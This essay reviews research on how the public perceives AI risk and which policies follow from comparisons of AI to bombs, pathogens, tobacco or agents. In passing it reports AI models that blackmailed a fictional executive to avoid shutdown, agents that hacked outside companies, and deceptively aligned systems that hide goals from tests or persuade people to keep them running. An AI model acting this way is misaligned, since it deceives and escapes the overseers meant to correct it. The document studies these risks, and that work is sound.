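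The group that worried about control mostly meant control over companies. Its members complained that firms were chasing profit and that nobody was watching the people who write the software. AI researchers who warn of "loss of control" usually mean that people could lose control of the AI. Someone who already wants stricter rules for the industry could easily hear that phrase as a call for regulation and agree with it without understanding the warning.

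Later polls also found more concern about misuse than about AI acting on its own. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, nonetheless concluded that they were "much more worried about AI being used by people to do harm to others". Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, whose most common fears were losing jobs (64 per cent) and becoming dependent on AI for thinking (56 per cent). According to 新智元's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, respondents were given a list of 20 harms, and far more worried about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI going out of control by itself. Anthropic sells AI and has an interest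 in what the public fears, but its result agrees with those of two polling organisations that used different questions.

These surveys support the critics' description of what people believe but weaken their explanation of it. Civiqs did not compare AI to anything before asking its question, and misuse still came out well ahead of misalignment. Years of nuclear comparisons in the news may have influenced the answers, but a simpler explanation is that people know about fraud from their own lives and about rogue AI mainly from films.

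Another reason may be that people notice some AI failures but not others. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 Americans scenarios, based on publicly reported incidents, about a fictional chatbot. Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that come from a developer's earlier decisions, such as how it collected its data. An unwanted goal also arises during development, and a deceptively aligned system would keep it out of its output, so misalignment is the kind of failure that ordinary use is least likely to reveal.

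The surveys suggest that Byrnes was right to think newcomers often miss the difference between misuse and misalignment. But advocates' impressions of their listeners are weak evidence about the effect of comparisons, because advocates remember the conversations that went badly and rarely know what a listener believed beforehand.

### The comparisons people choose for themselves

People also have their own comparisons for AI. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked about a thousand Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like…". They collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024, and grouped most of them under 20 metaphors. The most common were a tool such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10 per cent), a brain (10 per cent), a search engine (9 per cent), an assistant (8 per cent) and a robot (8 per cent).

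None of the 20 groups of metaphors is a weapon, a disease, pollution or tobacco, which shows that these comparisons come from people who want to warn about AI and are not how most people picture it. The public may still accept such comparisons, because Cheng and colleagues asked for the best metaphor for how AI works, and few people would answer that with a bomb.

Metaphors that describe AI as an agent are much more common. The groups for assistants, robots, genies, children, teachers, friends, animals, gods, fairy-tale characters and thieves make up about a third of answers. Tools, search engines, computers and libraries make up nearly another third. Metaphors that treated AI as human-like became 34 per cent more common over the period, as more people described AI as a teacher, friend or assistant and fewer as a computer or search engine.

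Much of the public already pictures AI as something that acts, but as something friendly. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to score how warm each metaphor was, and the average was positive for every group except metaphors of AI as a thief, which made up 0.5 per cent. Even people who compared AI to a child or a genie mostly wrote about its ability to learn or its magical powers. Only a few described an agent that could turn on its owner, such as the participant who called AI a tame wolf that "has potential to be dangerous". These people already think of AI as like a living thing, so an advocate who compares it to a tiger cub only has to persuade them that it may not stay friendly.

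People's metaphors were also correlated with their attitudes. A statistical model that included the metaphors explained 21 per cent of the variation in people's trust in AI, compared with 12 per cent for a model that used only demographics and experience with AI. But this doesn't show that metaphors change minds, since people may call AI a thief because they already distrust it.

### Agreement about the size of the risk

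Pollsters have asked people several times whether they agree with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 59 per cent of Americans agreed. Some of those who disagreed thought other problems were more important, and others did not believe that AI would cause extinction. Both objections concern the size or urgency of the risk, and someone could raise either without a view on whether a person or an AI would start the disaster.

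Agreeing with the statement doesn't reveal such a view either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how a Harvard audience responded to the same statement. Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk on why superintelligent AI would be deadly, and Greg Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, 93 per cent agreed with the statement beforehand and 96 per cent afterwards. Their agreement is unsurprising, since they had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. For comparison, the paper cites agreement of 70 per cent in a 2023 poll of American voters and about 40 per cent among Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

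The event did more to change how likely people thought the disaster was. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent. Among the 15 people who had heard little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. There was no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him.

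Kestin and Soares asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction". Someone who expects a dictator to kill everyone with AI-designed viruses could answer 70 per cent, and so could someone who expects an AI to do so against everybody's wishes. Soares's talk was about misalignment, so most of the audience probably had that in mind, but their answers don't show whether they did.

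### When people know how it happened

If most people could not imagine an AI acting against its user's wishes, a better comparison would make little difference. Carro and Lagnado tested something close to this with a story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts and people lose money. They wrote three versions, showed each to a different group of 50 to 60 people, and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how far the user and the AI had each caused the losses.

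| What happened in the story | User as cause | AI as cause |
|---|---|---|
| The user ordered the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 82 | 62 |
| The user asked the AI to make money, and it chose to hack accounts | 51 | 80 |
| The AI decided by itself that money would give it influence, and hacked accounts | 48 | 78 |

When the user ordered the crime, participants rated the user 20 points above the AI. When the user asked only for money, they rated the AI 29 points above the user. The losses and the hacking were the same in both versions, so changing who chose the crime moved the gap by almost 50 points. Ratings of blame followed the same pattern. Once they know the facts, ordinary people can evidently tell misuse from an AI doing something its user did not ask for.

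They distinguished less between an AI that picks a bad method for its user's goal and an AI with a goal of its own, rating the two almost the same. So people may understand that an AI can misbehave and still not expect it to have aims that last beyond the task.

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. When an AI ordered a person to hack the accounts, participants rated the person as more of a cause than the AI, by about 83 to 57. They had also rated the person higher in the original version, where the person gave the order and the AI carried it out. So when both parties meant to do the harm, participants rated the human as more of a cause, whichever of them was in charge. People who hear that AI could cause a catastrophe, but not how, may likewise imagine a human culprit. That would help explain why misuse leads in the surveys, though Carro and Lagnado did not test it.

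When the story included a developer, participants saw both the AI and the developer as causes of the outcome. In one version the developer knew that the system could attack banks and released it anyway to beat competitors, and in another it skipped the security tests. Participants judged the developer about equally causal in both. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user, especially when the user had asked only for money, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI.

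In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. Participants gave the user who had asked only for money a rating of 25 as a cause, instead of 51. Describing the AI in more detail seems to have drawn attention away from the user.

An earlier experiment found that wording alone could have a similar effect. After Christie's sold a portrait made with AI for $432,500 in 2018, Ziv Epstein and three colleagues studied how people divided the credit for such pictures. They reported in 2020 that describing the AI as a tool or as an agent changed how human-like people thought it was, which in turn affected how they divided credit and responsibility among the people involved. Participants in both the portrait study and the bank story knew what had happened and only had to assign credit or blame,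 whereas someone who hears AI compared to the bomb has to imagine what will happen.

### A warning that includes the bomb

The closest thing to a test of a hazard comparison is part of a larger experiment about language. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether words like "think" and "decide" change people's views of AI. They surveyed Americans with no background in computer science before and after they read seven or eight pages, and kept the 815 participants who passed a reading test.

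Most participants read neutral articles, either about large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or about recommendation systems such as Netflix's. Hou and colleagues prepared two versions of each set, one presenting AI roughly as an agent and the other roughly as a tool. In the agent version, the AI was the subject of the sentence and did human-like things. In the tool version, "the model performs a task" became "the model is used to perform a task".

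Hou and colleagues analysed the results with Bayes factors, which show how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. They counted a factor above 3 as moderate evidence and one above 10 as strong. On twelve of thirteen questions, the data favoured the hypothesis that wording made no difference, and the thirteenth was inconclusive. For statements about people losing control of AI, the factor in favour of no effect was about 7, but it was only 1.9 for the articles about language models alone. Reading once about an AI that "thinks" apparently does little to make people fear that it will escape control. The articles were neutral and explanatory, though, and Hou and colleagues point out that small effects could add up over years of exposure.

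A separate group of 97 people read a packet of warnings. It began with an excerpt from a paper by Hendrycks and two colleagues, which described how a Soviet officer prevented the launch of a nuclear torpedo in 1962 and warned that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". The next paragraphs explained how an AI might "go rogue", drift from its original goals, seek power and behave well only during tests. The packet also included a newspaper article about Hinton and an account of experiments in which AI models blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to shut them down.

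These readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive. Their ratings fell by 0.40 on a five-point scale, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a real change. Their confidence in safety testing also fell, by 0.32, with a Bayes factor of 37. The result on loss of control was inconclusive. Their agreement with statements about it fell slightly, by 0.14, although they had just read several pages about AI escaping control.

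The way Hou and colleagues asked about control probably explains this fall. To avoid repeating themselves, they used different statements before and after the reading. The earlier statements were easy to accept, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, while the later ones were much bolder, such as that people may become unable to turn off advanced AI. Agreement fell in all five groups, with the largest fall among people who had read about recommendation systems.

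Comparing the groups with one another avoids this problem, because Hou and colleagues assigned people to the packets at random and asked everyone the same final questions. All five groups began with similar averages, between 3.17 and 3.23. Afterwards, the people who had read the warnings were the most willing to believe that AI could escape control, with an average of 3.07. The two groups who had read about language models averaged 2.88 and 2.81, and the two who had read about recommendation systems averaged 2.44 and 2.49. Hou and colleagues did not report a test of these differences, and the smaller ones could be due to chance.

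The reading test also provides some evidence about comprehension. Four of its nine questions for this packet were about misalignment, such as what "goal drift" means and what the AI had threatened to do in its blackmail message. Participants needed at least seven correct answers to stay in the study, and so at least two of those four, and 97 of the original 100 stayed in. The nuclear comparison did not stop them from taking in the explanation that followed it. But they were answering multiple-choice questions about a text they had just read, which is easier than working out what a warning means.

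This counts against a strong version of the third premise, that people who hear about the bomb can no longer take in a different causal story. It doesn't test the weaker version, that people assume the bomb's causal story when the speaker gives no other. Nobody in the experiment read the nuclear comparison without the pages on rogue AI, or those pages without the comparison, so we can't tell which changed people's views.

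After reading the warnings, people also described a chatbot in more human terms in a short writing task. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor was 2.7, which is inconclusive by their own standard.

### Messages meant to persuade

Campaigners have tested their messages too, usually to learn what makes people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, gave 1,063 Americans 18 short messages about AI on six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four of the messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Because people had to choose, the method ranks messages well but does not show whether anyone found the winning message convincing.

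Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle overall and did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk had the lowest overall score. Trippenbach and colleagues think people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and have trouble engaging with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. They took these ideas from research in other fields and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the same happens with AI.

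Their discussion of nuclear weapons bears on the third premise. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did affect public opinion, although nuclear war also threatens everyone's life. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that the danger was not abstract to viewers, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, a nuclear comparison may gain its power from images of burning cities. Nobody has such images of an AI escaping its owner, so the part of the comparison that is easiest to picture fits misalignment least.

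The consulting firm Engagious tested a script about the dangers of AI that didn't compare it to anything else. For its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), groups of conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened. In the July round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

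By August the details of how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face had become public, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of that attack. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that catastrophic risks stopped sounding like scaremongering. After hearing about AI systems that deceived people and broke into computers, participants began to mention films and television, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *Star Trek*. Nobody had given them a comparison with an agent, though the new script's references to science fiction and Hollywood must have helped them find these.

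The August script also differed from the July one in other ways, and Engagious did not run the two versions at the same time, so the difference in response cannot be attributed to the attack alone. The script warned of people causing a catastrophe with AI, people using AI to control others and AI threatening humans by itself. Engagious did not separate these risks, so a rising dial could have been a response to any of them. Participants in the July round supported all six of the policies they heard about, such as government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Support for a policy therefore does not reliably show which disaster someone has in mind.

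### An experiment that would test the third premise

None of these researchers compared AI to a hazard for some people and to an agent for others, then asked both groups how they thought an AI disaster would happen. Such an experiment would need only a short text and a few questions. The 2011 experiment that described crime as a "beast" or a "virus" is a good model, because everyone got the same facts and only the comparison changed.

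All six groups of participants would read a short news item in which scientists warn that advanced AI could kill a very large number of people. Two groups would read no comparison, two would read that the scientists compared AI to a hazard, and two that they compared it to an agent. One group in each pair would also read one sentence of explanation, for example that an AI system might come to pursue goals nobody gave it and resist attempts to switch it off.

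Researchers should compare AI to several hazards and several agents, because the critics' argument implies different results for different hazards. If the critics are right, bombs would suggest misuse, cigarettes a company that puts profit first, and a natural pandemic something that spreads without anyone's help. The hazards and agents should also be about equally frightening, which researchers could check in a small trial beforehand. Otherwise a tiger cub might produce different answers from a bomb simply because it is less alarming.

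After reading, participants would describe in their own words how the disaster might happen, and people who did not know which version each participant had read would sort the descriptions. Participants would then answer closed questions about who starts the disaster, who wants it and whether the AI's owner could stop it. Asking these first would reveal that an AI might start a disaster against its owner's wishes. A final question about how many people might die would show whether the comparison had conveyed how severe the disaster could be.

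The group that reads no comparison is essential. The table shows two invented sets of results for participants who did not read the explanation. Each figure is the percentage who describe an AI pursuing goals that nobody gave it. The starting point of 8 per cent comes from the Civiqs survey.

| What participants read | If a hazard comparison hides misalignment | If a hazard comparison has no effect |
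|---|---|---|
| No comparison | 8% | 8% |
| Hazard comparison | 4% | 8% |
| Agent comparison | 16% | 16% |

The agent comparison does better than the hazard comparison whether the hazard comparison hides misalignment or merely fails to mention it. Researchers who tested only those two would conclude that hazard comparisons mislead people, even if those comparisons left people's views unchanged. If hazard comparisons hide misalignment, people who care about it should stop using them, but if they merely fail to mention it, people can keep using them to convey the size of the danger and explain misalignment separately.

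The experiment would have to be fairly large, because so few people think of misalignment unprompted. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 8 to 4 per cent at the usual significance threshold, researchers would need about 550 people in each group, or 3,300 for all six. With 97 people in each group, as many as read the warnings in Hou and colleagues' experiment, the chance would be only about one in five. The closed questions would need fewer people, since more will probably pick an AI's own goals from a list than think of them unaided, and detecting a fall from 30 to 20 per cent would take only about 290 people in each group.

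The groups that read the explanation would test whether it can correct a comparison. If people who read the bomb comparison and then the explanation understand misalignment as well as people who read only the explanation, the comparison does no lasting harm and advocates need to add only one sentence. If the first group understands it less well, the critics are right that the comparison itself makes misalignment harder to understand. Researchers should also ask participants the same questions a week later, when many may remember the bomb but not the explanation.

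## Which policies and laws each comparison suggests

The critics' fifth premise is that people who hear hazard comparisons support remedies for misuse and accidents, and that these remedies don't address misalignment. Someone who remembers the bomb a week later, but not the explanation, may support whatever policy works for bombs. The 2011 experiment found that describing crime as a "beast" or a "virus" changed which policies people favoured, but neither Hou and colleagues nor Carro and Lagnado tested whether comparing AI to a hazard has the same effect. We can still check whether the remedies address misalignment.

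Each comparison suggests a different policy or law. Governments limit who may have bombs, laboratories contain pathogens, climate treaties cap emissions, and courts make cigarette companies pay damages.

| Remedy | Against misuse | Against accident | Against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on who may hold the technology | Strong, while the limits hold | Weak, because permitted owners also make mistakes | Weak, because a permitted owner's system may still disobey |
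| Containment | Keeps outsiders away from the system, but not its owner | Strong, because the damage cannot spread | Strong until the system finds a gap or the company releases it |
| A cap on total activity | Some, because fewer people have powerful systems | Some, because companies hurry less | Buys time, but makes no system obey |
| Liability for makers | Depends on whether courts blame the maker for a user's crime | Strong, if the company can pay | Strong, if the company can pay and small harms come before large ones |

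### Limits on who may hold the technology

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) describes the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons as essentially an export cartel. A few countries control plutonium and enriched uranium, let others have nuclear energy, and refuse the materials to governments that want a bomb. The nearest equivalent for AI is a limit on sales of advanced chips, which Amodei wanted when he criticised sales to China.

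Such limits are mainly a defence against misuse, but they also give some protection against misalignment, because there are fewer developers who could lose control of a system. If each of 20 developers had a 2 per cent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. With three developers it is about 6 per cent. The limit does not reduce each developer's own risk, though, and if the three raced each other and that risk rose to 12 per cent, the total would be about 32 per cent.

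Horowitz and Kahn think that limits of this kind would fail in any case. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced chips into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and anyone who has a trained model can copy it. AI is useful in almost every industry, so companies have strong reasons to spread it. Even a crude old bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as its performance improves, although they allow that superintelligence might change this. They prefer bodies like the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization as models for AI standards.

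Klyman and Piliero also think AI is too widespread to restrict tightly. They count 51 notable models from companies in 2023 and two from governments, and they point out that peaceful and harmful models can't be told apart the way reactor fuel and bomb-grade uranium can. Klyman and Piliero would instead limit how states use AI, as the United States and China did with hacking in 2015, when they pledged not to use it to steal intellectual property. They would also have companies assess a model's risks before release, as laboratories do for research on lethal pathogens.

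These critics reject the nuclear framework, but their proposals still mostly address harms people cause with AI, such as running influence campaigns, making neurotoxins or attacking computer networks, and not misalignment. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute, which finds the nuclear comparison partly useful, points out that nuclear security comes down to controlling people, while AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its creators. Three articles prove little about what audiences think, but they suggest that dropping the nuclear comparison will not necessarily lead audiences to think of misalignment, since advocates may instead compare AI to aircraft or medicines, which have no goals either.

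Some of the critics' proposals would help against misalignment anyway. Klyman and Piliero suggest that states notify each other of dangerous AI incidents and large training runs, modelled on an American and Soviet agreement about ships manoeuvring close together. If a government learns that a rival's system has escaped, it can prepare, whether or not the rival intended the escape.

### Getting there first

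A government that thinks of AI as a weapon should want to build it first, because it assumes it will control the AI and can use it to defend itself against everyone else. A government that worries about misalignment should reach the opposite conclusion, because the AI may not obey it and winning the race may only mean losing control before anyone else does.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) make this argument from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. Those people expect superintelligence to give the first state that develops it a decisive advantage over every other military, including those with nuclear weapons. If so, Katzke and Futerman argue, the system could also defeat the army of the state that built it, so losing control of it would threaten that state's survival. They add that one state could gain such a lead only if the technology improved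 extremely fast, since otherwise its rivals would catch up or intervene. Engineers would then have very little time to develop new methods of control when the old ones stopped working.

In one example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling it and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster that threatens human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will develop superintelligence instead. It considers that outcome equally bad, because it would bring either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government concerned only with its own survival will therefore build the system, accepting a 10 per cent risk to avoid a 20 per cent one.

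The American government's decision depends on whether the risk of losing control of its own AI is smaller than the risk of a Chinese project. If inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent, it would do better to hold back. But if it believes that AI always obeys its owner, it sees no risk of losing control, and it will build even if inspections convince it that the chance of a Chinese project is only 1 per cent. A treaty that lets each side inspect the other can therefore persuade governments that take loss of control seriously, but it will do much less to persuade those that see AI only as a weapon.

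Game theory gives the same result. Suppose two countries each gain 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a country that holds back while the other races gains nothing. If racing alone is worth only 2, because the winner may lose control of the AI, each country will hold back as long as it trusts the other to do so. This is a trust dilemma. If racing alone is worth 15, because the winner gets a weapon it can control, each country will race whatever the other does, and both will end up with 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman argue that states face a trust dilemma and can escape it if they find a reliable way to verify each other's restraint. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

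Some people fear misalignment and still want to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and spend the time on safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, answer that he assumes China will not start a war to prevent this, and that Washington will care about safety when the time comes. They also quote a warning that officials who think defeat is worse than catastrophe might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Aschenbrenner's plan is coherent, but leaders would have a reason to give up part of their lead only if they believed their own system might disobey, so a leader who thinks of AI as a weapon would keep all of it.

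### A human must decide

In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed on a rule for military AI, under which neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

The rule that a human must make the final decision was designed for weapons, and it works well when a machine is wrong. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Unlike that system, a misaligned AI that needed an attack to happen could try to convince the officer by choosing which evidence to show him. He would then be involved in the decision without controlling it. The rule also doesn't protect against misuse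 if the human who decides wants to cause harm.

Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the rule will work. The Modern War Institute's essay cites Herbert Lin of Stanford University, who finds that governments' promises to keep "humans in the loop" often leave it unclear whether a human must also assess early-warning data or recommend targets. The rule's scope is also uncertain, since Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another only of major operations. On either reading, the rule would not cover agents that break into a company's computers, as OpenAI's did in July. It also applies to commanders, forbidding them to hand a decision to a machine, but a misaligned system might act without being handed one.

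In the same interview Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two positions are consistent if AI is a weapon, because a country is then safest with the better weapon and a person in charge of firing it. Neither position accounts for the risk that the American system itself might disobey.

### Containment

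A biosafety laboratory keeps pathogens behind sealed doors and air filters, which work whatever the pathogen is like. An isolated computer network similarly contains an AI whatever its goals. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported that the decision followed a series of incidents. A model with no connection cannot hack an outside company, whether it has misunderstood its task, learned an unwanted goal or received instructions from a malicious employee. Here the comparison to a pathogen suggests the right policy, because isolation also works against a misaligned agent.

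However, the barrier is harder to maintain against an AI system, which, unlike a virus, may search for gaps. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligent system could persuade people to leave it running. Engineers who test the barrier therefore have to look for gaps as a clever opponent would, which is unnecessary when testing air filters.

Containment also has to end if a company wants to sell its model, whereas a laboratory can keep smallpox locked up for ever. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company uses containment during research. When its own staff start using a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. When the public gets access, it adds protection against both misuse and misalignment.

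OpenAI has also borrowed the idea of a safety case from aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce safety documents, ideally of this standard, before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity and makes it hard to match the rigour of the older industries. A reactor's safety case also relies on tests that the reactor cannot recognise as tests, and developers can no longer safely assume this of AI.

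### Caps on total activity

Governments that cap emissions can let companies trade permits, because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. But the risk from computing power used to train AI depends on how companies divide it among models. A thousand small models and one enormous model may need the same number of chips, but perhaps only the enormous one could escape its owner's control. Under a tradable cap, a single company could buy all the permits and build the enormous model. A cap meant to prevent misalignment would therefore have to limit the size or ability of each system instead of total computing power.

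Better algorithms would also weaken a cap on computing power. Several groups have proposed international restrictions or a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would accept the monitoring this would require. Even if states did, the researchers expect that developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, then after five years a developer that stayed within a fixed limit could train a system that would have needed 32 times the limit at the start. By contrast, a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in five years will do about as much harm as a ton emitted now.

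A cap on AI would still slow development, and the extra time could help with all three kinds of risk. Companies could test more carefully, governments could prepare for misuse, and researchers could look for ways to make systems reliably pursue the goals people give them. But unlike a cap on emissions, which reduces the harm directly, a cap on AI only postpones misalignment unless someone uses the time to solve it.

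### Explosives, tigers, products and employees

The lawsuits against tobacco companies suggest making AI companies pay for the harm their systems do. Tort law, which decides when one person must compensate another, usually requires the victim to prove that the other person was careless. American courts make exceptions for harm caused by explosives, wild animals, defective products and employees, so an AI company's liability may depend on which of these a judge thinks its system resembles.

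**Explosives.** A company that blasts rock or stores dynamite is strictly liable for the harm it causes, meaning it must pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. The law treats these activities as abnormally dangerous because they are uncommon and remain very dangerous even when done carefully. Strict liability can also cover misuse by others. In 1978, Alaska's supreme court held the companies responsible for an explosives store strictly liable for the damage after thieves broke in and blew it up.

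The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. Developers would then pay for the harm even if they had not been careless. This is useful for misalignment because nobody yet knows which precautions would reliably prevent it, so a victim would struggle to prove that a developer had failed to take them.

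Weil also recognised that a company cannot pay for a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $50 billion plans to release a system that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is $5 million. A precaution that cost $200 million and halved the risk would save other people an expected $500 million but the company only $2.5 million, so the company would have no financial reason to take it.

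Weil's solution is for courts to award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. If the system also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a minor incident, punitive damages of $10 billion would add $1 billion to the company's expected costs. A precaution that also halved the chance of minor incidents would save the company about $500 million and be worth taking. The method depends on minor incidents happening first. The hacks of 2026 were such incidents, but a deceptively aligned system might avoid causing any until nobody could stop it.

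**Wild animals.** Someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage. The rule for dynamite is much the same, but the reason for the tiger rule fits misalignment better, because the danger comes from what the animal does by itself. The traditional rule for dogs is more lenient, making owners strictly liable only if they knew or had reason to know that the dog was dangerous. If courts applied the dog rule to AI, a developer would become strictly liable once its model had shown a tendency to deceive people or break into computers. That could discourage developers from looking for such tendencies, unless courts interpreted "reason to know" broadly.

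**Defective products.** A manufacturer must pay for the harm that a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), and applies to products released from 9 December 2026. However, manufacturers generally escape liability under the directive if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer could use this defence if its system had hidden an unwanted goal from every available test. Product rules also apply only once a company has put the product on the market, so they don't cover a model that escapes during training. The rules for explosives and tigers don't have this gap, because they apply to anyone who stores explosives or keeps a tiger. In *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Maas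 also warned that treating AI as a product may leave out risks that arise during development.

**Employees.** An employer must pay for the harm that employees wrongfully do in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them carefully. If courts treated an AI system as an employee, the company that deployed it would be liable for the system's full share of the fault as well as its own. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this could discourage companies from replacing staff with AI, because they could not escape liability by blaming the system's autonomy.

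The rule that makes employers liable for their employees' acts generally doesn't cover an employee who acts purely for his or her own purposes. In Carro and Lagnado's stories about hacked bank accounts, an AI that chose to hack because its user had asked for money was still serving the user's purpose, so the rule would probably apply. An AI that hacked the accounts to gain influence for itself would be more like an employee who robs a bank for personal gain, and its owner might not have to pay. The employee comparison describes misalignment better than the explosives comparison, but it would give victims less protection in the clearest cases of misalignment.

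In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose treating AI systems as agents while holding the people and organisations behind them responsible. They argue that current AI programs do not have intentions as people do, so laws that depend on intention might leave nobody liable for what the programs do. They would have courts judge an AI system's behaviour by an objective standard, such as whether it took reasonable care. If courts did not ask what the system intended, a company would find it hard to argue that the system had acted for itself.

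### Whom jurors blame

Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens when jurors want to blame the AI itself. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases in which AI contributed to unintended harm. The cases involved a faked kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a dangerous weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI system.

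Of the 190 participants who passed comprehension checks on both cases, 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. Participants blamed the AI more often when the company had also contributed to the harm. They gave it some fault in 40 per cent of judgments about the manuscript and 37 per cent of those about the deleted data, the two cases where the company had contributed, compared with 16 per cent for the kidnapping and 10 per cent for the weight-loss plan.

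The researchers then told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the company, the user and the victim. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73 per cent), some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user. This may overstate the problem, because increasing everyone's share in proportion would also raise the victim's. But in 26 of 95 judgments (27 per cent), the victim or the user received more than a proportional increase would have given them.

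One participant at first gave the victim 10 per cent of the fault, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. After losing the option to blame the AI, the participant gave the victim 25 per cent, the company 30 and the user 45. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court reduced the compensation by the victim's share of the fault, the victim would be entitled to $75,000. If the company had simply taken over the AI's share, the victim would be entitled to $90,000. If the user had no money and the company owed only its own share, the victim would receive $30,000, compared with $55,000 if the company had taken over the AI's share.

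Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless users and deployers of AI, which would let the victim in the example collect the full $75,000 from the company. The rule would not help when the AI's share moves only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgments. One objection is that jurors might invent fault for an innocent company so that the victim gets paid. But when participants learned about rules like this one, under which a small change in percentages could greatly change the payout, they changed their findings enough to cross the threshold in only ten of 258 judgments.

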